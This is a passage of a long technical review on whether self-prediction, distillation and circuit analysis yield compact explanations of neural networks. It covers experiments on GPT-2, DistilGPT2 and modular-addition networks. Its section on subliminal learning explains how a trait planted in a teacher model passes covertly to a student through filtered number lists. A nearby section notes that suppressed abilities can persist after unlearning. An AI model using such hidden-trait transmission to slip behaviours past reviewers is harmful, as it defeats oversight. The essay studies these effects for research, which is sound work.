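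In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tried to test models' control over their internal states without letting the text reveal the target. They made models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn. The score depended on a feature of the models' internal activity, such as how positive the sentence seemed, but the models were not told this. To raise the score, a model had to change its activity without changing its words. In some settings the models had a statistically significant effect on the feature, but it was small and varied between models and datasets.

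None of these tests requires simplicity. A model's detailed representation of its own states could be as complicated as the states themselves. The model might then meet Singh and colleagues' conditions without having the compact account that Lillicrap and Kording think understanding needs.

### Predictions that take less work than running the model

Self-prediction would be better evidence of a compact account if it took much less computation than producing the output. Many language models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model could predict its answer without writing that reasoning, it might have a shorter way to reach the answer.

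In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict its own choices in ethical dilemmas with two options. They let the model reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it made each choice. They then asked it to predict its eventual choice without reasoning and, for comparison, to solve the dilemma immediately. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without having to simulate it in full.

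Another explanation is that asking a model to predict its considered choice might make it analyze the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' own analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives this some support. The request made one layer spread its attention over more of the text. When they transferred this attention pattern to a run without the request, it accounted for 23.9% of the shift in the answer. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. That would improve the answer without requiring any self-knowledge.

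Their other tests included predicting a particular word of a reply and identifying which of five similar questions had produced a given reply. Across all the tests, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), this time without fine-tuning. But the tests compared each model with the average of other models, so Song and colleagues' point about similarity applies here too.

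### Reporting decision weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a model could also describe the rule behind its choices. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. Each weight set how much a feature, such as the price of a flat, counted in a decision. The models could then report the weights, which they couldn't have guessed from general knowledge about what people prefer because the weights were random.

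The correlations between reported and actual weights were reportedly about 0.54 and 0.50, so the reports account for about 29% and 25% of the variation in the actual weights (the squares of the correlations).

This is closer to an explanation than anything self-simulation provides. Suppose a model scores each flat as

score = 0.8 × space − 0.5 × price + 0.2 × light

and picks the flat with the highest score. These three numbers predict its choice between any two flats, and a person can use them without running the model. If the reports were accurate enough, the person would have a short stand-in for this part of the model's behaviour.

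The model may still produce these reports without examining its decision process. Fine-tuning on thousands of choices might also store the fact that space matters a lot, which the model could retrieve when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, according to Singh and colleagues. A person could similarly remember being told to put space first and repeat this without observing how they actually choose.

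Naphade and colleagues found that training a model to behave in a certain way can also make its self-reports match that behaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. It then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training had included no questions of that kind. This may be because it associated each label with the original question and repeated the label whenever that question appeared.

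To test whether a model observes its own decision-making or retrieves a stored description of it, researchers could alter the part of the network that makes the decisions and leave any stored description alone. The model's reports should then change only if they are based on observation. The difference matters for faithfulness, because a stored description can become false without the model's reports changing. Someone who only wants to predict the model's choices can ignore the difference as long as the reports stay accurate.

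### Does self-prediction make a network simpler?

Another possibility is that learning to predict itself changes a network. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) propose that a network can make the task easier by becoming simpler. Their networks predicted their own internal activity, not their outputs. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, and gave them the extra task of predicting the activity of some of their own units. Training minimised

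loss = w_c × (classification error) + (w_s/n) × Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i, âᵢ is the network's prediction of aᵢ, and n is the number of units the network predicts. The settings w_c and w_s determine how much each task counts. Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activity easier to predict.

Premakumar and colleagues used two measures of complexity. The simpler one is the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. A small spread means that many weights are close to zero and have little effect.

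The other is the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, which roughly measures how many of a network's weights matter. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. For a network with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², this region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight doesn't affect the loss, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ = ½.

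In the theory behind this measure, describing a model well enough to fit n examples takes roughly λ log₂ n bits. For the 60,000 training images in the standard set of handwritten digits, reducing λ by 1 saves about 16 bits.

For the digits, Premakumar and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, and trained each version ten times. Networks with the self-prediction task generally had a lower RLCT and a narrower spread of final-layer weights than those without it. Giving the task more importance usually increased both effects. They removed the self-predicting outputs before measuring, so they were comparing networks of the same size. A larger network trained on the photographs also became simpler by both measures, and they report significant reductions on all three tasks. For the digits and photographs, they show the sizes of the reductions only in graphs.

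The simpler digit networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, except that the two smallest networks often failed to learn the digits when the extra task counted for 20 or 50 times its basic weight. Their RLCT values were also anomalous, because training had not reached a minimum at which the measure makes sense.

Premakumar and colleagues describe the effect as a form of regularisation, which means discouraging complicated solutions during training, most commonly by penalising large weights. Their comparison with networks that have no extra task shows that adding the self-prediction task simplifies a network, but any extra task might have a similar effect.

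The digit networks could have predicted their activity without learning anything compact about themselves. The layer that makes the predictions receives the hidden units' activity as its input, so it could predict perfectly by copying that input. While its predictions are still imperfect, a network can also reduce the error by shrinking both the activity and the predictions. Halving both cuts the squared error to a quarter. Shrinking them wouldn't by itself explain the narrower spread of weights, since weaker activity needs larger weights to produce the same classification scores.

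Two comparisons would help test Premakumar and colleagues' explanation. The first is with a network that has an ordinary penalty on large weights, adjusted so that its accuracy is the same. The second is with a network that has to predict the activity of a different, fixed network, which it couldn't simplify by changing itself. If the predicting network's complexity still fell as much as a self-predicting network's, the explanation would be wrong.

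Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites the result but describes a different experiment, which trains a network to predict what will happen when part of it is changed.

Even if the effect is real, the simpler network may be no easier to interpret, as with Hinton and colleagues' small digit-recogniser. A lower RLCT means that more weights can vary without affecting the result, but researchers still have to find out which weights matter and what they do.

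## Experiments that train a small model to copy a large one

Training a network to predict itself may make it simpler as a side effect. Engineers get a smaller network directly through distillation, which trains a small "student" network to copy a large "teacher". If accurate prediction needs only simplicity to amount to understanding, a small student that reproduces its teacher's outputs should be a big step towards understanding the teacher.

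The people who developed distillation wanted cheaper models, not explanations. Some of Buciluă and colleagues' teachers in 2006 combined thousands of simple models, and according to Stanton and colleagues, a single small network could match or beat them. In the usual method, which adds Hinton and colleagues' softened probabilities, the student minimises

loss = (1 − w) × (error on the correct labels) + w × D

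where w is the weight given to the teacher and D measures how far the student's softened probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The teacher in the earlier example gave raw scores of 10 to BMW, 4 to garbage truck and 0 to carrot. A student that swaps the last two scores still has BMW as its top answer. At T = 1, D is only 0.014 bits, so training would hardly correct the swap. At T = 5, D is 0.13 bits, almost ten times as much.

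### Students that fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues wanted to know how closely students match their teachers, so they set w to 1 and ignored the correct labels. They often used a student with the same design as its teacher, which could match the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights.

On an easy task, the student copied the teacher almost perfectly. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, so it was right only about 85% of the time. With enough images to learn from, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, including most of those the teacher got wrong.

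Results were much worse for a deeper network, ResNet-56, that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. Even after Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the student's training data, it agreed with its teacher on less than 80% of test images. With few artificial images, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so it could not have been an exact copy. With more of them, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate.

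The experiments also included a teacher made of five networks and many ways of varying the training images. The highest agreement between student and teacher was 86%. Students trained to copy a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as much, so much of the agreement came from both models being right.

Size doesn't explain why the students failed to match the teacher, since some had exactly the teacher's design. The students also failed to match it on the images they trained on. ResNet-20, a smaller network, agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after the usual 300 passes through the data and on only 83% after 5,000.

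To find out what was going wrong, Stanton and colleagues started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

starting weights = λ × (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

Training ended at a poor match when λ was 0.25 or less, but reached nearly 100% agreement when λ was 0.375. A perfect solution existed in every case, but training found it only when it started nearby.

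*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) attributes the mismatch to the difference in size instead. Students disagreed most with the largest teachers, and these teachers also produced the least accurate students. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) give another reason in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*. Larger teachers give the wrong categories more similar probabilities, so the student learns less about which categories are alike. Increasing the differences between those probabilities helped the student. A student's size may well matter when it is far smaller than its teacher, but Stanton and colleagues' results show that having enough weights doesn't guarantee a match.

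### Improvement without a teacher

If students don't copy their teachers closely, distillation may make them more accurate for some other reason. Mason-Williams (2024), in *Neural Network Compression*, compared distillation with two other ways to shrink a network, removing some of its weights and rounding the weights. The other two methods produced networks that behaved like the original, but distilled students differed from their teachers as much as independently trained networks did. Mason-Williams concluded that distillation transfers no knowledge.

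A second workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation*, weakened that conclusion. In two of the three network designs it tested, students resembled their teachers measurably more than the comparison networks did. But the similarity was smaller than expected, and "teachers" that gave only uniform probabilities or random noise also improved accuracy.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models on images, sounds and text. In their main experiments, every student had the same design and starting weights as its teacher. They compared the distilled students with two kinds of control network. The first was trained on the labels alone, with the examples in a different order. The second was trained with the same loss function as a distilled student, but the teacher's probabilities were replaced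 with equal probabilities for every category, which contain no information.

Each row of the table gives results for one teacher. For the distilled students and the networks with equal probabilities, it shows the results for the best of three values of w.

| Task | Disagreement with teacher: labels alone | Disagreement with teacher: distilled | Accuracy: labels alone | Accuracy: distilled | Accuracy: equal probabilities |
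|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.5% | 4.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Photographs | 15.3% | 15.1% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| Photographs, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 13.6% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken words | 14.4% | 11.4% | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |

In the first two rows, distillation barely brought the student closer to its teacher. In the other two, it clearly did, but equal probabilities still gave the highest accuracy. Training with equal probabilities is called label smoothing, a well-known way to improve accuracy by discouraging a network from becoming too confident. So a student that becomes more accurate after distillation may have learned nothing specific to its teacher.

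When students became more like their teachers, they mostly copied mistakes. With the teacher trained on altered images, agreement on the teacher's wrong answers rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on its right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues present this as a safety concern. Part of the imbalance is unavoidable, because two accurate networks already agree on most of the right answers. But shared mistakes are better evidence of fidelity, since the correct labels alone can't explain them.

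Other experiments suggest that the teacher's probabilities do matter. In *Testing knowledge distillation theories with dataset size*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues found that distillation's advantage over ordinary training was much larger when data was scarce. They conclude that label smoothing can't explain this and that the teacher's small probabilities carry useful information. The two sets of results may be compatible, because a student with plenty of labelled examples can learn from them which categories are alike, so the teacher's probabilities add less.

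### Learning a different cue

A student can also match its teacher for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues built pictures with up to three cues to the right category: a small photograph, a picture of an item of clothing, and a box of scrambled pixels on the photograph. Each category of photograph always went with the same type of clothing, and the position of the box also indicated the category. The researchers could remove any of these cues from the teacher's or the student's training pictures.

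When both sets of pictures had the box, the teacher and the student learned to use it almost perfectly and ignored the photograph and the clothing. The two models therefore matched internally in that respect, but perhaps only because the box was the easiest cue to learn.

In other cases the student and teacher used different cues. Suppose the teacher has learned to use only the box, and the student's pictures contain both the box and the clothing. The teacher gets the right answers from the box, and the student can learn to give the same answers using the clothing. Wu and colleagues observed students learning cues in this way that their teachers had never used.

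Their experiment with strings of 0s and 1s is even clearer. The teacher learned a hard rule that uses some of the digits to pick out a section of the string, then gives whether that section contains an odd or even number of 1s. In some of the student's strings, two extra digits had an odd number of 1s exactly when the chosen section did, so the student could get the answer from those two digits alone. The student never learned the hard rule if this shortcut worked for every string. If the shortcut failed for some strings, the student eventually learned the rule, but took longer when those strings were rarer.

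A two-part code would favour the wrong explanation here. When the shortcut always works, it predicts all the teacher's answers on the student's data and takes fewer bits to describe than the hard rule, but the teacher doesn't use it. Preferring simple explanations leads to the right one only if the data include cases where the candidate explanations predict different answers.

Wu and colleagues also tried stricter kinds of distillation. One requires the student to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in each part of the input. This helped students learn the hard rule faster, as long as the shortcut sometimes failed. Another trains the student's last internal layer to carry as much information as possible about the teacher's. It gave the closest match to the teacher's outputs on the pictures but reduced accuracy by around 40%, perhaps because training stopped too early.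 Wu and colleagues warn that these effects vary between datasets.

### Inside GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

Wu and colleagues used their networks' outputs to infer which cues the networks relied on. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) looked inside a teacher and its student. The teacher was the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, and the student was DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million weights.

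They gave both models text such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", continuing the pattern and stopping just before the next number. They then subtracted each model's raw score for the last number in the text from its raw score for the correct next number. The difference was 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2, so GPT-2 gave the correct number about 450 times the probability of the wrong one, and DistilGPT2 about 40 times.

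To find each model's circuit for the task, Haskins and Adams replaced the activity of one component at a time with its average activity on scrambled sequences. They kept the components whose replacement reduced the score difference by at least 20%. Many of these were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The table shows how much the score difference changed when they replaced the main heads.

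| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated kinds of item | −28% | No such head |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Attends to the last number, to find its successor | −35% | −78% |

The student had dropped one of the teacher's heads and relied far more on the others. It also seemed to have merged two of GPT-2's later processing blocks, which compute the next number, into one. Another GPT-2 block pushed the answer slightly towards repeating the last number, and the student had no equivalent. Haskins and Adams found similar changes in two other pairs of models and on a task about people's names.

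DistilGPT2 therefore runs a shorter version of roughly the same procedure. Someone who studied only DistilGPT2 would learn a good deal about how GPT-2 continues a sequence. But they would miss the head that detects repeated items and the block that works against the right answer, and they would greatly overestimate how much losing one head harms GPT-2.

But DistilGPT2 may have kept the procedure because it inherited GPT-2's heads, rather than because it was trained to match GPT-2's outputs. All three of its heads in the table have the same number within their layer as the corresponding head in GPT-2 (4, 11 and 1). Each layer has 12 heads in an arbitrary order, so all three would match by chance only once in 1,728 times. DistilGPT2 probably started with copies of some of GPT-2's layers, as distilled models often do. In that case, training on GPT-2's outputs only adjusted heads it already had.

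Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well a student's components match its teacher's. Each of the teacher's components is paired with the most similar one in the student, and the score is the average over all pairs of

similarity × (1 − difference in influence)

Influence is how much the component matters for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two heads have a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 1 and 0.6, the pair contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

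GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 had a similarity score of 0.95 on the number task. The language model BERT and its student DistilBERT scored lower, at 0.89, although their performance on the task was closer. So closer performance didn't mean more similar mechanisms. The scores are hard to interpret because GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77, even though neither was trained to copy the other. A better baseline would be a six-layer model with DistilGPT2's design, trained on ordinary text without a teacher. If that model also scored 0.95 with GPT-2, DistilGPT2's score would show little about the effect of distillation.

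### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Starting weights matter even more in subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model began to name owls as its favourite animal. This worked mainly when the model that produced the numbers and the model trained on them came from the same starting model.

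A toy version with handwritten digits shows how this can happen. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a teacher network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. Training the teacher to recognise digits also changes the extra outputs, even though they aren't trained directly. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this happens because they depend on the same internal layers as the digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student has never trained on a digit, it recognises more than half of the digits it is shown, compared with 10% for guessing.

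A short calculation explains why this is possible. Let the student start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is what the teacher learned. For a given input, let g list how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · Δ. One small training step of size η to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by

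η (g · Δ) g

How far this step moves the student in the direction of Δ depends on the step's dot product with Δ, which is η(g · Δ)². A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the student starts with different weights, g · Δ no longer describes the difference between their outputs, and the argument fails.

The calculation holds only for small changes, which may be why Stanton and colleagues saw no benefit from giving students their teachers' starting weights. Both teacher and student had trained for a long time from random weights, so they had moved far from where they began. Students given their teachers' starting weights agreed with them on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other random weights.

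*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. An instruction such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's activity much as adding such a vector would. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. Students learned random vectors too, but those didn't correspond to any trait. The same vector has different effects on the numbers that different models write, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

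The effect is fragile. Researchers usually fine-tune these students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complicated it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. Transfer also depended on the opening instructions. One student named wolves 50% of the time when given the same opening instructions as in training, but only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model.

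The effect of rank suggests that simplicity can sometimes lead a student to the same cause that produced its teacher's numbers. A student that can change every weight has many ways to reproduce those numbers. If it can make only a simple change, adopting the teacher's preference may be one of the few ways that work. But if the rank is too low, the student can't make even that change.

Researchers still disagree about what the student acquires. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found a clear steering vector only in students whose teachers had been given one. Students whose teachers had only been told to love an animal picked up the preference without a clear vector. They also found that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. This suggests that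 the link between animals and numbers comes largely from chance features of the weights, not from meaningful associations such as cats and the number nine.

A person who read the lists of numbers would learn nothing about owls. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues couldn't detect the trait in the lists even with another language model's help. The student could use the information in them because it already had nearly all of the teacher's weights. Its success doesn't give anyone a simpler account of the teacher.

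### Matching outputs without the hidden ability

Conversely, a student can match all the tested outputs and still lack something the teacher has. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this with unlearning, which means training a model to stop using an unwanted ability. The ability often comes back after a little more training, so unlearning seems to hide it without removing it.

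Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random starting weights to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the English-only model.

The researchers then trained all three models on Korean. The student that had once been bilingual learned it quickly, while the student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. A similar experiment, in which the unwanted ability was multiplication and division, had the same result.

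Before the Korean training, comparing the two students' outputs could hardly have told them apart, yet the bilingual student's weights still held much of what it needed for Korean. A short description of its outputs would leave this out, so it would not be a good stand-in for that student.

The experiment also suggests a practical way to remove an ability from a model. Developers can first suppress the ability, then distil the model into a student with random weights, which learns the wanted behaviour but mostly does not acquire the suppressed ability. Lee and colleagues found that they could save computing power by partly scrambling the suppressed model's weights and using the result as the student, instead of starting from fully random weights. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model as resistant to relearning the ability as a new model trained on perfectly filtered data,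 with 60–80% of the computation.

Subliminal learning and this method are compatible if hidden traits pass mainly between models that share starting weights. Lee and colleagues' students started from random weights and shared nothing with their teachers except the outputs they trained on. A further test would be to start a student from the suppressed model's original, untrained weights and see whether the hidden ability came back more easily.

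### Students that people can read

None of these students was built for people to read. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton distilled a digit-recognising network into a soft decision tree, which was. At each branching point, the tree multiplies the image's pixels x by a set of weights, adds a constant b, and goes right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Each end point of the tree has a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. A person can explain an answer by following the most likely path and viewing the weights at each branching point as a picture, which shows the strokes that send an image left or right. The tree was more accurate when trained on the network's probabilities than on labels alone, but still less accurate than the network.

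A tree with eight levels of branching has 255 branching points. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, each branching point needs 785 numbers. The total is about 200,000, nearly as many as the 227,000 weights of the adding network. Despite its similar size, the tree is easier to follow because any one answer depends mainly on eight branching points, so a reader can ignore the rest.

Following the path through a decision tree explains the tree's answer, but it explains the network's answer only if the network makes similar distinctions. Training the tree on the network's outputs doesn't ensure that. Boix-Adserà's method for extracting trees at least checks whether the network's internal activity contains each of the tree's conditions.

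*On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, published in 2023, claims that distillation makes ordinary image classifiers easier to interpret as well. Its evidence is that distilled students have more concept detectors. The measure comes from a method called network dissection, which compares the areas of an image where a unit is most active with areas that people have labelled as, say, "dog" or "grass". The overlap is

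(area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its overlap with that concept, across many images, passes a threshold, usually 4%. If a unit highlights 100 pixels, a dog covers 100, and they share 10, the overlap is 10/190, or 5.3%, which is enough. So a "dog detector" may respond mostly to other things.

The paper attributes the increase to the information about similar categories in the teacher's probabilities, and it compares students with and without that information. This comparison is better evidence than the count alone. The count measures only whether single units line up with labelled concepts, not how the network combines those units to reach an answer or whether the teacher has the same ones. It can also change while the network's outputs stay exactly the same. For example, where a layer only adds up weighted inputs, mixing several units together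 and adjusting the next layer to undo the mixing might make the detectors disappear.

People may find it easier to guess what a student model's parts do if the model has more detectors. Only tests on people could show whether they would also predict or explain its behaviour better.

### What success and failure prove

A small student that closely matches its teacher's outputs puts an upper limit on how complicated those outputs are on the tested inputs, even if nobody can read the student. This is because the student and a list of corrections together form a two-part code for the outputs.

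This limit can be very loose. Suppose a student with a million weights agrees with its teacher on 86% of images in 100 categories. Listing the teacher's answers takes 6.6 bits per image, while listing corrections to the student's answers takes about 1.5, a saving of 5.1 bits per image. At 32 bits per weight, the student itself takes 32 million bits, so the student and its corrections are shorter than the full list only when there are more than 6 million images.

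Failure to distil a network proves much less. Stanton and colleagues' students failed to match their teachers perfectly even though a perfect match existed, so a small student's failure doesn't show that the teacher has no small equivalent. Even if someone failed to distil the adding network into one with a thousand weights, the one-line rule would still predict every answer.

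## Small networks whose learned algorithm can be checked

The one-line rule predicts the adding network's answers but doesn't describe how the network computes them. For this network and a few other small ones, researchers have described the algorithm itself and checked their descriptions against the weights. Such a description can be far simpler than the network, but it leaves something out, and proving that the omitted part doesn't matter can be very hard.

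### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the adding network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The 113 numbers are spaced 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees apart, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. These angles add up to 401.4 degrees, a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

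The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, it can get the sine and cosine for a + b by multiplying and adding:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

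On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. If the right answer is 13, it scores 1 and 12 scores 0.998, the cosine of 3.19 degrees. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the steps between neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 3.19 degrees, and adds up the scores. If all five circles count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 12 gets about −2.

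Several checks support this account. The network's final weights turn the activity of 512 internal units into 113 scores. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each circle, reproduce those weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The units' activity fits the formulas less exactly. For one circle, the two products in the cosine formula should have equal coefficients, but they were 44.6 and 43.6. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies (one for each circle), the network did no better than chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

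A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.44 million scores, but a two-part code for the scores is still shorter with an exact copy of the network. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve, the formula saves about 2.2 bits per score (½ log₂ 20). Correcting its errors would still take about 43 million bits, compared with 7.3 million for the copy.

But the remaining 5% doesn't help the network add. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on the test sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The part the formula misses is therefore needed to reproduce every score, but not to explain why the network succeeds.

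### From memorising to generalising

The network did not start out using angles. It soon got every training sum right but kept failing on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training examples. Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking.

Once they knew which five frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues could go back and follow the two methods separately through training. They measured the network's error with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measurements changed steadily well before the jump. From them, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

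- The network memorises the training sums.
- It gradually develops the angle method, while the memorised answers remain.
- Weight decay, a training rule that pulls all weights towards zero, removes the memorised answers.

The jump comes in the last phase, after the network has learned the general method. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers spoils the general method's results until that phase. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they trained without weight decay or a similar penalty.

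*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes the network as a mixture of a memorising circuit and a generalising one. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with smaller weights, and weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

These phases suggest how the length of a description changes during training. A plain copy always takes 7.3 million bits, because the number of weights stays the same. A list of the memorised answers takes about 26,000 bits. The angle method needs only the formula and ten numbers (five frequencies and five coefficients), which take about 190 bits. In the middle phase a description has to cover both methods, so it should be longest just before the memorised answers disappear. This is only an inference, because Nanda and colleagues tracked errors, not description lengths.

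If this account is right, the network learns the general method first and becomes simpler later. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, it would reach the highest grade of understanding only in the last phase, when it stops relying on memorised facts. This change can't be detected from accuracy on the training sums, which is already perfect in the first phase.

### The same answers from different algorithms

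Some networks that add modulo 113 don't follow these formulas. Zhong and colleagues found an alternative method, which they call the Pizza, and they call the method above the Clock. The Pizza starts by averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle, whereas the Clock multiplies sines and cosines.

A 12-hour clock shows why averaging works. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The numbers 7 and 11 add up to 18, which is also 6 on the clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. So the midpoints of all pairs with the answer 6 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line.

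The method fails for 12 and 6 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. On a 113-hour clock, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite and give only a weak signal. A network can make up for this by using other circles, on which the same numbers are farther from opposite.

The Clock's score for an answer c depends only on how far c is from a + b. The Pizza's score also depends on how far apart a and b are. Comparing all the scores, rather than just the top answers, can therefore distinguish the two algorithms.

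The algorithm a network learns depends partly on how it is trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits just by changing the training settings. The number of frequencies a network uses also varies with its architecture. One-layer transformers use between three and eight, but simpler one-layer networks without attention use as many as possible, which is 56 for addition modulo 113.

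The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm covers these cases. Other work also suggests that networks use similar methods across different tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* extends the angle method to tasks such as combining two rearrangements of a list, by treating each rearrangement as an operation like a rotation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures and draws the answer.

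Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on how much detail a description includes. "Put the numbers on several circles and combine the results" is short and true of both, but it doesn't predict that the Pizza's scores will weaken when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle. The shorter description applies to more networks but predicts less about the inside of each one.

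### Proving that a network finds the largest number

An explanation can closely match a network's behavior on the inputs people have tried and still be wrong about others. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore tests explanations by whether they help prove how accurate a network is. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights and a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the possible sequences.

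The networks divide their attention among the four numbers and copy each number to the output in proportion to the attention it gets. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. A 50 gets more than 99% of the attention if the other three numbers are all 45, but only about 53% if they are all 49.

The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing its effect on attention left accuracy practically unchanged. The last number also has a direct path to the output that bypasses attention, but this path contributes little.

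Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways to construct these proofs. A proof's length is the number of operations needed to check it. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The next proof takes far less work because the network's attention, its copying and its direct path can be analysed separately. The attention step produces a weighted average, so if the network can handle each distracting number on its own, it can handle a mixture of them. For example, the researchers don't have to check the sequence 50, 12, 30, 7 if the network gets the right answer on every sequence where the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and the other two places contain only 50s, 7s and 12s, or only 50s, 7s and 30s.

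The proof therefore needs to cover only about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. It assumes the worst order for each combination, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters. It is called the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values for each number in the sequence, which is 64 here.

The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. The researchers can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case in each group, which means going through pairs of numbers instead of triples.

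The table gives the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Main fact it uses | Operations to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
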